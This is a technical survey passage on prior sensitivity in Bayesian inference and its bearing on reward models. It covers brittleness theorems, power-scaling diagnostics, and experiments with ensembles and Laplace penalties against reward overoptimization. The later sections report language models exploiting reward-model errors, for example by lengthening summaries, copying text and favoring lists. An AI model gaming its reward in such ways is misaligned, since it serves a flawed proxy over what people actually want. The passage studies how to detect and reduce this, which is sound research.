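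Their most informative experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, but the agent doesn't know which arm is which. In a risky world, choosing the better arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agent has a prior over whether the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign this a probability and plans for the worse case.

| World | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
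|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a badly wrong prior causes, but in the mostly safe world its median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. Each choice of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such choices.

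The comparison also favors caution because the alternative uses an extreme prior. The regret figures imply that the trap is triggered on 1% of pulls, for an average loss of 10 per pull. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm is better would therefore avoid the arm with the trap whenever it gives the risky world a probability above 4%. Much of the protection comes from giving the risky world a non-negligible probability, which an ordinary prior can also do.

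In another experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent had only ranges for the two arms' reward probabilities, 0.3 to 0.7 for the first and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second, and both probabilities could change every round. It always chose the second arm, which guarantees a reward probability of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents whose priors put all their weight on one combination of the ranges' endpoints, and they note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have made the same choice.

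They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in one box if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which contains 1. Their agent took only the first box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, which is the best policy for those payoffs. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this tests how it handles an environment that responds to its policy rather than how it handles an uncertain prior.

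Computing the worst case can be very hard. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient learner for a case where the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and linear equations define the credal sets. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that covers the combinations of arms and average outcomes seen so far. It scores each arm by its worst outcome, with a penalty that gives less weight to outcomes far outside the ellipsoid, and plays the arm with the highest score. If the results stray too far from the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it, which happens only about $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds. Regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, and no learner can do substantially better.

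Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. One such change is to let the outcomes form a simplex, the natural shape when each outcome is one of several categories, such as a rater's favorite among three or more responses. Finding the best arm is then hard even for someone who knows the true credal sets. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once the sets are known, but learning the sets is hard. An agent with thousands of reward weights would therefore probably need approximations, which would add further assumptions.

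### Brittleness

The contamination class changes the prior but keeps the likelihood fixed. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, allow small changes to both and prove that the range of posterior estimates can be at least as wide as the range of values possible under the original prior. They measure the size of a change by total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two models assign to any event, or by the Prokhorov metric, which also treats small shifts in the outcomes as small changes. Their theorem covers nearly all common models with continuous data. It holds however small the permitted change and however many the observations, provided the measurements are precise enough.

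Their example estimates the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 from one observation, $x = 0.5$. In model *a*, the distribution shifts from the left end of the interval to the right as a parameter $\theta$ increases. With a uniform prior on $\theta$, the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. Model *b* is the same except in a tiny gap around 0.5, where the probability density is divided by a billion whenever $\theta$ is below 0.999. If the gap is a millionth wide, the two models differ by no more than about a millionth in the probability of any event. But under model *b*, the observation is almost impossible unless $\theta$ is at least 0.999, so the posterior estimate is close to 1. If the density in the gap is instead reduced for all but the lowest values of $\theta$, the estimate is close to 0. Hong and colleagues likewise changed a person's policy only in tiny intervals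 around the observed actions.

Fixing some properties of the prior does not remove the problem. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2018), the same three researchers fix the joint distribution of the first $k$ moments of the unknown distribution (its mean, its mean square and so on) and leave the rest of the prior open. For any $k$, the posterior estimate of the mean can still lie anywhere between 0 and 1 if the measurements are precise enough.

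The required precision can be absurd, however. For one version of this problem, Owhadi and colleagues prove that the upper bound is at least

$$1 - 4e\left(\frac{2k\delta}{e}\right)^{1/(2k+1)},$$

where $\delta$ is the measurement error. To guarantee an upper bound of 0.9, $\delta$ must be about one millionth for $k = 1$ and about $10^{-23}$ for $k = 5$. The formula gives only a sufficient condition, but Owhadi and colleagues themselves conclude that at a fixed precision the brittleness disappears once $k$ is large enough.

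### When inference is robust

Bayesian inference is robust to small errors if there are finitely many possible outcomes, or if a finite number of parameters can describe everything the modeler is unsure of. Owhadi and colleagues illustrate the first case with a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. If a coin drawn from the bag lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the one that always lands heads is 0.91. If the fair coins are replaced with ones that land heads 49% of the time, the probability rises to 0.93. A modeler who assumes that the bag holds 100 coins and that the ordinary ones are fair would still answer 0.91.

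Inferences about reward can be sensitive to small changes in the model even though a pairwise comparison has only two outcomes, because a language-model data set seldom repeats a prompt and the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. If closeness between models is measured on average over prompts, the modeler must allow models that differ only on the exact prompts in the data set. Such a model could make the recorded choices almost impossible under every reward function except an extreme one. Requiring the choice probabilities to be nearly right for every prompt rules this out.

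Even then, small errors multiply. In another example, Owhadi and colleagues assume that every candidate model gives each observation the right probability to within a factor $\gamma$, and find an upper bound of

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma^{-2n}}$$

on a posterior probability whose upper bound was 0.5 before the data. At $\gamma = 1.01$, an error of only 1%, the bound is 0.88 after 100 observations. It is the result of even odds and the largest possible likelihood ratio, which is $\gamma^2$ for each observation. At $\gamma = 1$ the bound stays at 0.5, because every candidate then predicts the data equally well and nobody can learn anything from them. In a blog post about these results, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) describe learning and robustness as to some degree antagonistic.

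### Replies to the brittleness theorems

One objection to model *b* is that nobody would propose it before seeing the data, because its gap has to sit exactly where the observation fell. Owhadi and colleagues answer that worst-case priors always depend on the data, including in the contamination class, so the objection would dismiss all robust Bayesian analysis. They are right that the method works this way, but the gap is still not believable. People who study human choice have good reason to expect similar answers to nearly identical prompts, and a class of models that assumes this similarity excludes the gaps.

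Owhadi and colleagues accept that one can ask how much the posterior would vary between priors on typical data rather than on the worst data. Even then, some instability remains. Suppose the true distribution lies outside one modeler's model, and a second modeler uses the same prior but reserves a probability of one in a million for distributions very close to the truth. The two priors are almost identical, but with enough data only the second modeler's posterior converges to the truth. This example involves no gap, and the second modeler gets the better result.

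A theorem that Björn Sprungk published in 2020 supports the case for stability. It states that, for fixed data and a bounded likelihood, a small enough change in the prior or in the log-likelihood changes the posterior at most in proportion. For the prior, the reason is short. Let $\pi$ and $\pi'$ be two priors, $p$ and $p'$ the posterior probabilities they give to a set $A$, and $m$ the average likelihood under $\pi$. Then

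$$p - p' = \frac1m\int L\,(\mathbf 1_A - p')\,d(\pi-\pi'),$$

where $\mathbf 1_A$ is 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere. The function multiplying $d(\pi-\pi')$ varies by at most the largest likelihood $L_{\max}$, so the difference is at most $L_{\max}/m$ times the total variation between the priors.

Sprungk's theorem is consistent with the brittleness theorems because it uses a different measure of how much the model changes. Models *a* and *b* differ by a millionth in total variation, but they are far apart by Sprungk's measure because their log-likelihoods for the actual observation differ by about 21 for almost every $\theta$. Owhadi and colleagues object to a similar remedy that measures closeness by KL divergence, because a modeler cannot check KL closeness from discrete data.

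Sprungk also found that the posterior becomes more sensitive as it concentrates. In the two-feature example, the factor $L_{\max}/m$ equals the $R$ of the contamination bound, because some harmful reward function fits the data as well as any other. A change of 0.001 in the prior can therefore move the probability that B is harmful by at most 0.008 after 100 comparisons of feature 1, and by at most 0.076 after 10,000.

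## Power-scaling checks on a fitted model

Robust Bayes bounds cover a class of priors, and the worst prior often determines the answer. A more modest check is to strengthen or weaken the prior slightly, see how far the posterior moves, and then do the same with the likelihood. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a routine diagnostic that usually requires no refitting.

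### Reweighting posterior draws

Power-scaling raises one component of the model to a power $a$ close to 1. The two perturbed posteriors are proportional to

$$p(\theta)^a\,p(\mathcal D\mid\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(\theta)\,p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)^a .$$

A power above 1 strengthens the component, and one below 1 weakens it. Raising a Gaussian prior to the power $a$ keeps its mean the same and multiplies its precision $\lambda$ by $a$, so its standard deviation is divided by $\sqrt a$. Scaling the likelihood is like multiplying the number of independent observations by $a$. A learning rate changes the likelihood in the same way, but modelers use it to get a better posterior, whereas they use power-scaling only to see how much the original posterior changes.

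The method starts with draws $\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(S)}$ from the original posterior. In the ratio of the perturbed posterior to the original one, the unscaled component cancels, so each draw needs only the weight

$$w_s = p(\theta^{(s)})^{a-1} \quad\text{or}\quad w_s = p(\mathcal D\mid\theta^{(s)})^{a-1}.$$

At $a = 2$, for example, the weight for prior scaling is the prior density at the draw. Weighted averages of the draws then estimate averages under the perturbed posterior. These estimates become unreliable if a few draws carry most of the weight, so Kallioinen and colleagues smooth the largest weights by fitting a Pareto distribution to them. They also use the fit to check whether the weights are too uneven to trust and, if so, shift and rescale the draws to match the perturbed posterior better.

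### Measuring the shift

To measure how far a quantity's distribution moves, Kallioinen and colleagues compare its cumulative distribution functions before and after scaling, $P$ and $Q$. They use the cumulative Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{CJS}(P\Vert Q) = \int P\log_2\frac{2P}{P+Q}\,d\theta + \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\int (Q-P)\,d\theta .$$

Adding the divergences in both directions, dividing by $\int (P+Q)\,d\theta$ and taking the square root gives a distance between 0 and 1. The sensitivity is the rate at which this distance grows per doubling of $a$, estimated from $a = 1.01$ and $a = 1/1.01$.

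They treat a sensitivity of 0.05 or more as worth investigating. For a standard normal distribution, a sensitivity of 0.05 means that doubling the power moves the mean by about 0.3 standard deviations or changes the standard deviation by about 30%. The threshold is a convention, and they suggest changing it to suit the application.

A simpler measure is how fast the posterior mean changes per doubling of the power. This rate equals $\ln 2$ times the covariance, across the draws, between the quantity of interest and the log density of the scaled component.

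### Diagnosing the cause

The two sensitivities together suggest a diagnosis.

| Prior sensitivity | Likelihood sensitivity | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The data dominate the prior |
| High | High | The prior and the data conflict |
| High | Low | The data are uninformative relative to the prior |

Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5, and the likelihood is a normal curve centered at 5 with standard deviation 1. The posterior mean is 4.31. Squaring the prior lowers it to 3.79, while squaring the likelihood instead raises it to 4.63. These opposite shifts indicate a conflict between the prior and the likelihood. With a prior standard deviation of 10, squaring the prior would move the mean only from 4.95 to 4.90.

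Kallioinen and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in a regression that predicts body fat from 13 simple measurements. They gave every coefficient the same prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the resulting estimates looked reasonable. But in the check, the coefficient for wrist circumference had a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09, while no other coefficient had a prior sensitivity above 0.03. Wrist circumference varies much less than abdomen circumference (a variance of 0.83 versus 102.65), so a prior that was loose for the abdomen was tight for the wrist. After they rescaled each prior to the spread of its measurement, the wrist coefficient moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and its prior sensitivity fell to 0.00. A reward head that applies one $\lambda$ to features with very different spreads could have the same problem.

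A warning can also be a sign of a model that predicts badly. In a regression on crime rates in 47 US states, Kallioinen and colleagues compared two priors on the share of variation that the model explains. The prior with a sensitivity of 0.17 gave worse cross-validated predictions than the one with a sensitivity of 0.02.

Other warnings occur even when the model is correct. One simulation generated 1,000 data sets of 25 yes-or-no observations from a logistic model and fitted the same kind of model to each. Prior sensitivity was high for data sets that were separable, or would have been with a few observations removed, and low for the rest.

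Kallioinen and colleagues found the same problem in real data on 100 genuine and 100 counterfeit banknotes, where six measurements completely separate the two groups. All six coefficients had prior sensitivities between 0.07 and 0.25. They note that this sensitivity will remain whatever prior the modeler chooses. Four coefficients showed the pattern for uninformative data, and the other two showed the pattern for a conflict between the prior and the data.

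Separable data can look like a conflict between the prior and the data. When raters chose the sourced response in all 100 comparisons, the posterior peaked at 3.4 with $\lambda = 1$. Squaring the prior lowers the peak to 2.8, and squaring the likelihood raises it to 3.9. Both sensitivities are high because the likelihood keeps rising with the reward while the prior peaks at zero, even though the data are consistent with a moderate reward.

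A badly chosen prior can also look like uninformative data. In a second simulation, Kallioinen and colleagues rescaled two predictors so that their true coefficients fell increasingly far outside the prior. Prior sensitivity rose as the conflict grew, but likelihood sensitivity eventually fell because the prior was starting to outweigh the data.

### The reward head with two features

For the two-feature reward head, the 100 comparisons vary only in feature 1, so the prior alone determines the spread of feature 2's weight. Squaring the prior raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 and reduces that weight's standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, from 1 to 0.71. Squaring the likelihood does not affect the weight. This sensitivity to the prior but not to the likelihood is the pattern for uninformative data.

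The table shows distances calculated with the distance formula, using a Gaussian approximation of the posterior and 4,000 draws. Raters preferred the option with more of feature 1 in 74 of the comparisons.

| Quantity | Prior sensitivity | Likelihood sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of response A (the weight of feature 1) | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Weight of feature 2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Reward of response B | 0.08 | 0.02 |

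The check correctly separates the response that raters' judgments cover from the one that relies on an untested feature. However, the value for feature 2 is 0.08 for every $\lambda$, because the distance is relative to the width of the posterior. The warning is therefore equally strong at $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, although B's standard deviation is about three times as large at $\lambda = 0.1$. The check shows that the uncertainty comes from the prior, but it doesn't measure the prior's effect in units of reward.

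The choice of summary also matters. The posterior mean of feature 2's weight is zero at every power, so a modeler who checked only the mean would see no sensitivity. If a system picks the response with the higher pessimistic score, the difference between the two scores is more useful to check. With feature 1's weight held at 1, B leads A by 0.13 at $\lambda = 1$, and the lead initially shrinks at a rate of 0.32 per halving of the prior's power. Linear extrapolation from this rate predicts a tie at $a = 0.76$, close to the true value of 0.77.

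### What the check misses

A flat prior stays flat when raised to any power, so the check finds no prior sensitivity in a reward model that uses one, even in directions where the comparisons provide no information and the posterior has no finite width. The coefficients in the body-fat regression had flat priors by default, so Kallioinen and colleagues had to replace those priors before running the check.

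Power-scaling also cannot shift the mean of a Gaussian prior, so it doesn't test the effect of setting the prior mean for feature 2 to 0.5 instead of 0, which would raise B's estimated reward by 0.5. Kallioinen and colleagues suggest adding exponential tilting, which multiplies the prior by $e^{t\theta}$ and would shift a Gaussian's mean by $t/\lambda$.

Sugasawa (2024), in *Prior Sensitivity Analysis without Model Re-fit*, offers a way to test any specific alternative prior $\pi_*$ against the original prior $\pi$. The Hellinger distance $H$ between the two posteriors, which runs from 0 to 1, satisfies

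$$H^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E\big[\sqrt{\pi_*/\pi}\,\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[\pi_*/\pi]}},$$

where both averages are over the original posterior. For the shift of 0.5 in feature 2's prior, the distance is 0.18. If the alternative changes the prior for only one parameter and the priors are independent, the averages involve only that parameter. Sugasawa recommends starting from the wider prior and testing narrower ones, because the estimates can become unstable in the other direction.

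Passing the check proves little, as Kallioinen and colleagues show with data on 50 children who received a drug or a placebo for an ear infection. They deliberately used an unreasonable prior for how much the children differ from one another. The check flagged the parameter for these differences, but a modeler who checked only the drug's effect would have seen a prior sensitivity of just 0.01 and missed the problem. With reasonable priors, the estimated effect changed from −1.14 to about −1.5, and its posterior standard deviation nearly doubled.

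The likelihood can be wrong even when the posterior is highly sensitive to it. If all raters share a bias and the data set is large, the check will show that the data dominate the prior, but the estimated reward will still be wrong.

Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting priors just to make the warnings stop. They changed the wrist prior because it was unintentionally tight. If it had been based on real knowledge about wrists, the conflict might have been a reason to keep the prior and investigate the data.

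### Applying the check to neural reward models

A literature search in December 2026 found no published use of power-scaling on a reward model. The check requires posterior draws and the prior density and likelihood at each draw. Many neural reward models do not provide all of these.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a Laplace approximation to the posterior of a linear Bradley–Terry head, with an explicit Gaussian prior of precision $\lambda$. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses a Laplace approximation for a head of about 512 parameters, added after training on top of a frozen language model.

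Reweighting is more difficult for larger heads, and Sugasawa warns that it may be impractical with many parameters. For example, a LLaMA 7B head fitted to 1,000 comparisons has at least 3,096 directions without data. At $a = 1.01$, differences in prior density along these directions reduce the effective number of draws by about 14%. At $a = 1.1$, fewer than three draws in a million remain effective, so a sample of 4,000 is useless. For a Gaussian head, replacing $\lambda$ with $a\lambda$ in the covariance formula, and refitting the weights if the same prior shaped them, gives the perturbed posterior directly, without draws.

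Ensembles are harder to check. Five or ten members are too few to reweight, and they are not generally draws from a posterior. Their implicit prior usually has no computable density. Anchored ensembles do have an explicit Gaussian prior, but with so few members the modeler would still have to retrain them to scale it, multiplying the penalty for distance from the anchors by $a$ and dividing the anchors' standard deviation by $\sqrt a$. The mean-and-variance reward models that *RewardUQ* also describes have a single set of weights, so there are no draws to reweight.

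Predicted rewards are a better target for the check than individual weights. The comparisons may determine a combination of weights well without determining any of them separately, and rescaling a network's layers can change its weights without changing its outputs. Kallioinen and colleagues found a similar problem when they fitted a flexible curve to head acceleration in a simulated motorcycle crash. After they widened one prior, the predictions were no longer sensitive to the priors, but all four parameters still were, with sensitivity values from 0.12 to 0.35. The difference in reward between two responses is an even better target, because the comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward.

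Models with a separate reward function for each rater need extra care. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (Potter, Everett and colleagues, 2025) applied power-scaling to models of how one aggressive episode triggers another in 70 young psychiatric inpatients with autism. Models fitted separately to each patient were highly sensitive when the patient had few recorded episodes. A hierarchical model, which assumes that the patients' parameters come from a common distribution, was robust.

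The same would probably hold for raters with few labels, but robustness would not mean that a rater's estimated preferences came from that rater's own answers. Kallioinen and colleagues advise scaling only the top level of a hierarchical prior, so the check does not vary the assumption that lets the model borrow information from other people. Scaling the likelihood in such a model is also like collecting more answers from each rater rather than recruiting more raters.

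### Priors on a mixture of raters

A mixture model needs a prior on how common each type of rater is. Giordano, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a common choice, the stick-breaking prior, in *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics*. This prior treats the population as a stick of length 1. The first type gets a random fraction of the stick, the second gets a random fraction of what is left, and so on without end. The fractions usually come from a beta distribution with a concentration parameter $\alpha$, and the first type's average share is $1/(1+\alpha)$. Larger values of $\alpha$ therefore spread the population over more types, but few modelers have a firm opinion about which value to use.

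Variational inference finds its approximate posterior by optimization, so Giordano and colleagues can differentiate the solution with respect to the prior and extrapolate linearly to other priors. Calculating the derivative was roughly ten times faster than refitting the model, and extrapolating to each further prior along the same path then took about a millisecond.

Another check varies the shape of the prior by multiplying its density $p$ by $e^{\varphi}$, where $\varphi$ is any function between −1 and 1. An influence function shows where extra prior density would raise or lower the quantity of interest. In the linear approximation, the worst case is $\varphi = 1$ wherever the influence is positive and $\varphi = -1$ wherever it is negative. Power-scaling uses only one shape of perturbation, $\varphi = (a-1)\log p$, so it can miss a sensitivity that this worst-case check would find.

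The changes are restricted to multiplicative ones because Giordano and colleagues prove that the linear approximation is uniformly accurate when such changes are small enough. No such guarantee is possible if the distance between two priors is measured by the area between their densities, because a prior that is almost zero in a tiny region can be very close to another by that measure and still change the variational objective enormously.

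The prior's influence depended on which quantity was being estimated. For measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species, increasing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 4 raised the prior expected number of clusters from 1.5 to 15. The posterior number of clusters among the observed flowers stayed close to three, but the number expected among 150 new flowers ranged from 3.0 to 5.6. Similarly, a reward model's estimate of the number of types among existing raters could be stable even if the prior largely determined how many more types to expect among future users.

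Their other examples gave mixed results. In data on mouse genes, changing the expected number of clusters from 2 to 50 changed the probability that two genes share a cluster by at most about 0.03. In genetic data on 155 Taita thrushes, an endangered bird, the worst-case prior nearly halved the estimated share of one ancestral population in a group of unusual birds. The linear approximation was also less reliable for the thrush data. It overstated the sensitivity of one group's estimated ancestry and missed a large change in the estimate for a single bird.

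Giordano, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics (Rejoinder)* that such derivatives are easy to compute, but that it is hard to show they extrapolate to priors people care about. They illustrate this with a derivative that estimates the gap between a distribution's mean and its median. The estimate can never exceed 1, although the true gap can be any size.

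The two-feature head has the same limitation. The derivative predicted the tie at $a = 0.77$ well, but extrapolating linearly to $\lambda = 0.1$ gives response B a pessimistic score of −0.16, while the true score is −1.19. Giordano and colleagues still found the influence function useful in the thrush data for choosing, with little computation, which priors to use in full refits of the model.

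## Experiments on optimizing against uncertain reward models

Power-scaling measures how much a score changes when an assumption changes. It can't show what happens when developers train a language model to raise that score, because training produces responses unlike those in the comparisons. Since 2023, several groups have run experiments with this kind of training. In most of them, combining several reward models or penalizing uncertainty delayed or reduced overoptimization, but neither method removed the errors that all the reward models shared.

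### Ensembles that differ only in their seeds

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles. Their gold model was an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model's scores determined which was labeled better. To imitate disagreement between raters, Coste and colleagues reversed a random 25% of the labels in one version of the data. They then trained five proxy reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. The five had the same data, base model and settings, and differed only in the random seed, which changed the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

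"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compared three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble of reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a variance penalty. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, using the mean still led to overoptimization, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

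The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training language models on a reward. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without a notable loss in performance. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

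The variance between members helps explain the result. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% when the score included a variance penalty. Training on the mean moved the language model toward responses the members disagreed on, and the penalty largely prevented this.

Coste and colleagues also varied the penalty weight and the ensemble size. Most reasonable penalty weights worked about equally well, and four members did about as well as five, while three did noticeably worse. The study did not vary the distribution of the starting weights, which acts as the ensemble's prior, but varying the penalty weight partly substitutes for this. Where the comparisons carry no information, doubling the spread of the starting functions quadruples the variance, which changes the penalty as much as quadrupling its weight would. The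 low sensitivity to the penalty weight is therefore indirect evidence that the prior's width mattered little in this setting.

The label noise in this experiment was unusually benign. When a random 25% of labels are reversed, the better response still wins 75% of the time, so the majority remains right for every kind of response. Real raters also make systematic mistakes. Every ensemble member saw the same reversed labels, so the spread between members did not include the variance that resampling the data would have added. Coste and colleagues decided against resampling because training on less data gave worse reward models.

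### Pretraining seeds and shared errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and varied an earlier stage of training. A reward model usually starts from a language model pretrained on a large body of general text. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in the seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

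The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, and they gave scores that were too high to the summaries the others ranked first. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore understates the uncertainty.

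The table gives results for best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task with the largest reward models. The win rate is the share of prompts where an even larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the starting model.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five pretraining seeds | 90% |

Pessimism added little to these gains. The ensemble mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall. Subtracting the standard deviation performed slightly better only for smaller reward models on the Reddit task. Most of the benefit thus came from averaging out the members' separate errors, which does not require using their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

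Under reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in the responses that neither kind of ensemble would have prevented, because all the members rewarded them:

- The dialogue assistant put about half its answers in list form, compared with 8% of responses in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long.
- They also copied about twice as much text from the original post.
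- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- These summaries also left out more of the numbers.

The preference data only slightly favored longer summaries and more copying, and did not favor lists. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. They expect dropout and other methods that do not measure distance from the data to have the same problem.

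A small calculation shows why a larger penalty may not help. Suppose that adding $x$ units of detail to a summary changes its true reward by $x - x^2/4$, which peaks at $x = 2$. Raters have compared only summaries with $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and every member assumes that the reward is linear in $x$. The members' slopes average 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At $x = 8$, the true change is −8, but the members' average is 6 with a standard deviation of only 0.4. Subtracting $k$ standard deviations gives

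$$(0.75 - 0.05k)\,x .$$

More detail always raises the score when $k$ is below 15, while even the first unit of detail lowers it when $k$ is above 15, although raters liked that unit. No value of $k$ puts the peak in the right place, because all the members share the mistaken assumption of linearity.

### A theorem on large ensembles

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove how the value of an ensemble depends on whether its members share a bias. They start from the known solution to reward maximization with a KL penalty of weight $b$. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, the best policy for a reward function $r$ is

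$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/b}.$$

Overrating a response by 1 therefore multiplies its odds relative to a correctly rated response by $e^{1/b}$. The factor is 2.7 at $b = 1$ and about 22,000 at $b = 0.1$, so reward errors do far more damage when the KL penalty is weak.

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the members $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are independent draws from a distribution over reward models, such as the results of training runs with different seeds. Let $R_n$ be the members' mean, $\bar r$ the distribution's mean, and $r^*$ the true reward. As $n$ grows, the true reward earned by the policy trained on $R_n$ approaches that of the policy trained on $\bar r$, and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The policy trained on $\bar r$ is the best possible under the KL penalty if the members are unbiased ($\bar r = r^*$), but if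 they share a bias, it is the best policy for the biased reward.

To prove this, Monteiro Paes and colleagues first show that replacing one reward function with another changes the true reward of the resulting policy by at most a constant times the root-mean-square difference between the two functions, measured on responses from the starting model. They then use the standard result that the mean of $n$ independent draws differs from $\bar r$ by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$.

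The constant may be very large. If no reward exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the constant is at most $e^{2M/b}/b$ times the standard deviation of the true reward. With $M = 5$, $b = 1$ and standard deviations of 1 for both the true reward and the members' individual errors, this bound guarantees a gap below 1 only for ensembles of more than 485 million members. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to choose an ensemble size, though it does establish the rate of convergence.

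For a more realistic example, suppose the true reward and the ensemble members' errors are independent and Gaussian across responses from the starting model. The true reward has variance 1, each of the $n$ members has its own error with variance 1, and all members share an error with variance $v$, which may be zero. At a fixed KL divergence, optimizing the ensemble's mean achieves a fraction $1/\sqrt{1+v+1/n}$ of the gain from optimizing the true reward.

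| Members | Share of the best gain, no common error | Share of the best gain, common error with $v = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 58% |
| 5 | 91% | 67% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 71% |

The members disagree equally in both cases because an error they all share cancels out of their differences. Their spread therefore does not show which column applies.

The errors that ensemble members share depend on what varies between them. Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed, so their $\bar r$ retains any error caused by the shared pretrained model or data set. Varying the pretraining seed averages out some of these errors, but not those caused by the architecture, the kind of pretraining text or the raters' mistakes. The theorem applies to the mean of the members' scores, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test it on ensembles. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum.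 In the experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-n came close to this optimum, but PPO fell well short.

### A Laplace penalty in best-of-n sampling

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that training several reward models takes extra memory and computation, even when each model adds only a small LoRA module. Yang and colleagues avoided most of this overhead by applying the Laplace approximation to the LoRA weights of one reward model. Their test closely followed that of Coste and colleagues, with the same kind of gold model and 12,500 sampled responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

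Without a penalty, the gold score eventually fell as the number of sampled responses grew. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance reduced this decline. The penalty was largest under the strongest selection, so the estimated uncertainty rose for the responses that the reward model was most likely to overrate. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better under weaker selection. An ordinary ensemble also did much better than a single unpenalized model, and applying the Laplace penalty to an ensemble improved the result further. Yang and colleagues state that the benefit extends to reinforcement learning, but their main results are for best-of-n.

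Their comparisons vary the form of the penalty and its weight $k$, but they all use the same type of Gaussian prior. In a direction without data, the standard deviation is proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, so the penalty depends only on $k/\sqrt\lambda$, and doubling $k$ has the same effect as dividing the prior precision $\lambda$ by four. In directions with plenty of data, $k$ still matters but $\lambda$ hardly does. Testing several values of $k$ is therefore only a partial test of sensitivity to the prior, because it also changes how much the system penalizes uncertainty that the data determine.

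The method also computes uncertainty around a single trained network. If that network has learned that more detail always increases the reward, the Laplace approximation captures uncertainty about how fast the reward rises, as the members' slopes did in the calculation above, but not the possibility that the reward peaks and then falls.

### Adjusting the KL penalty for uncertainty

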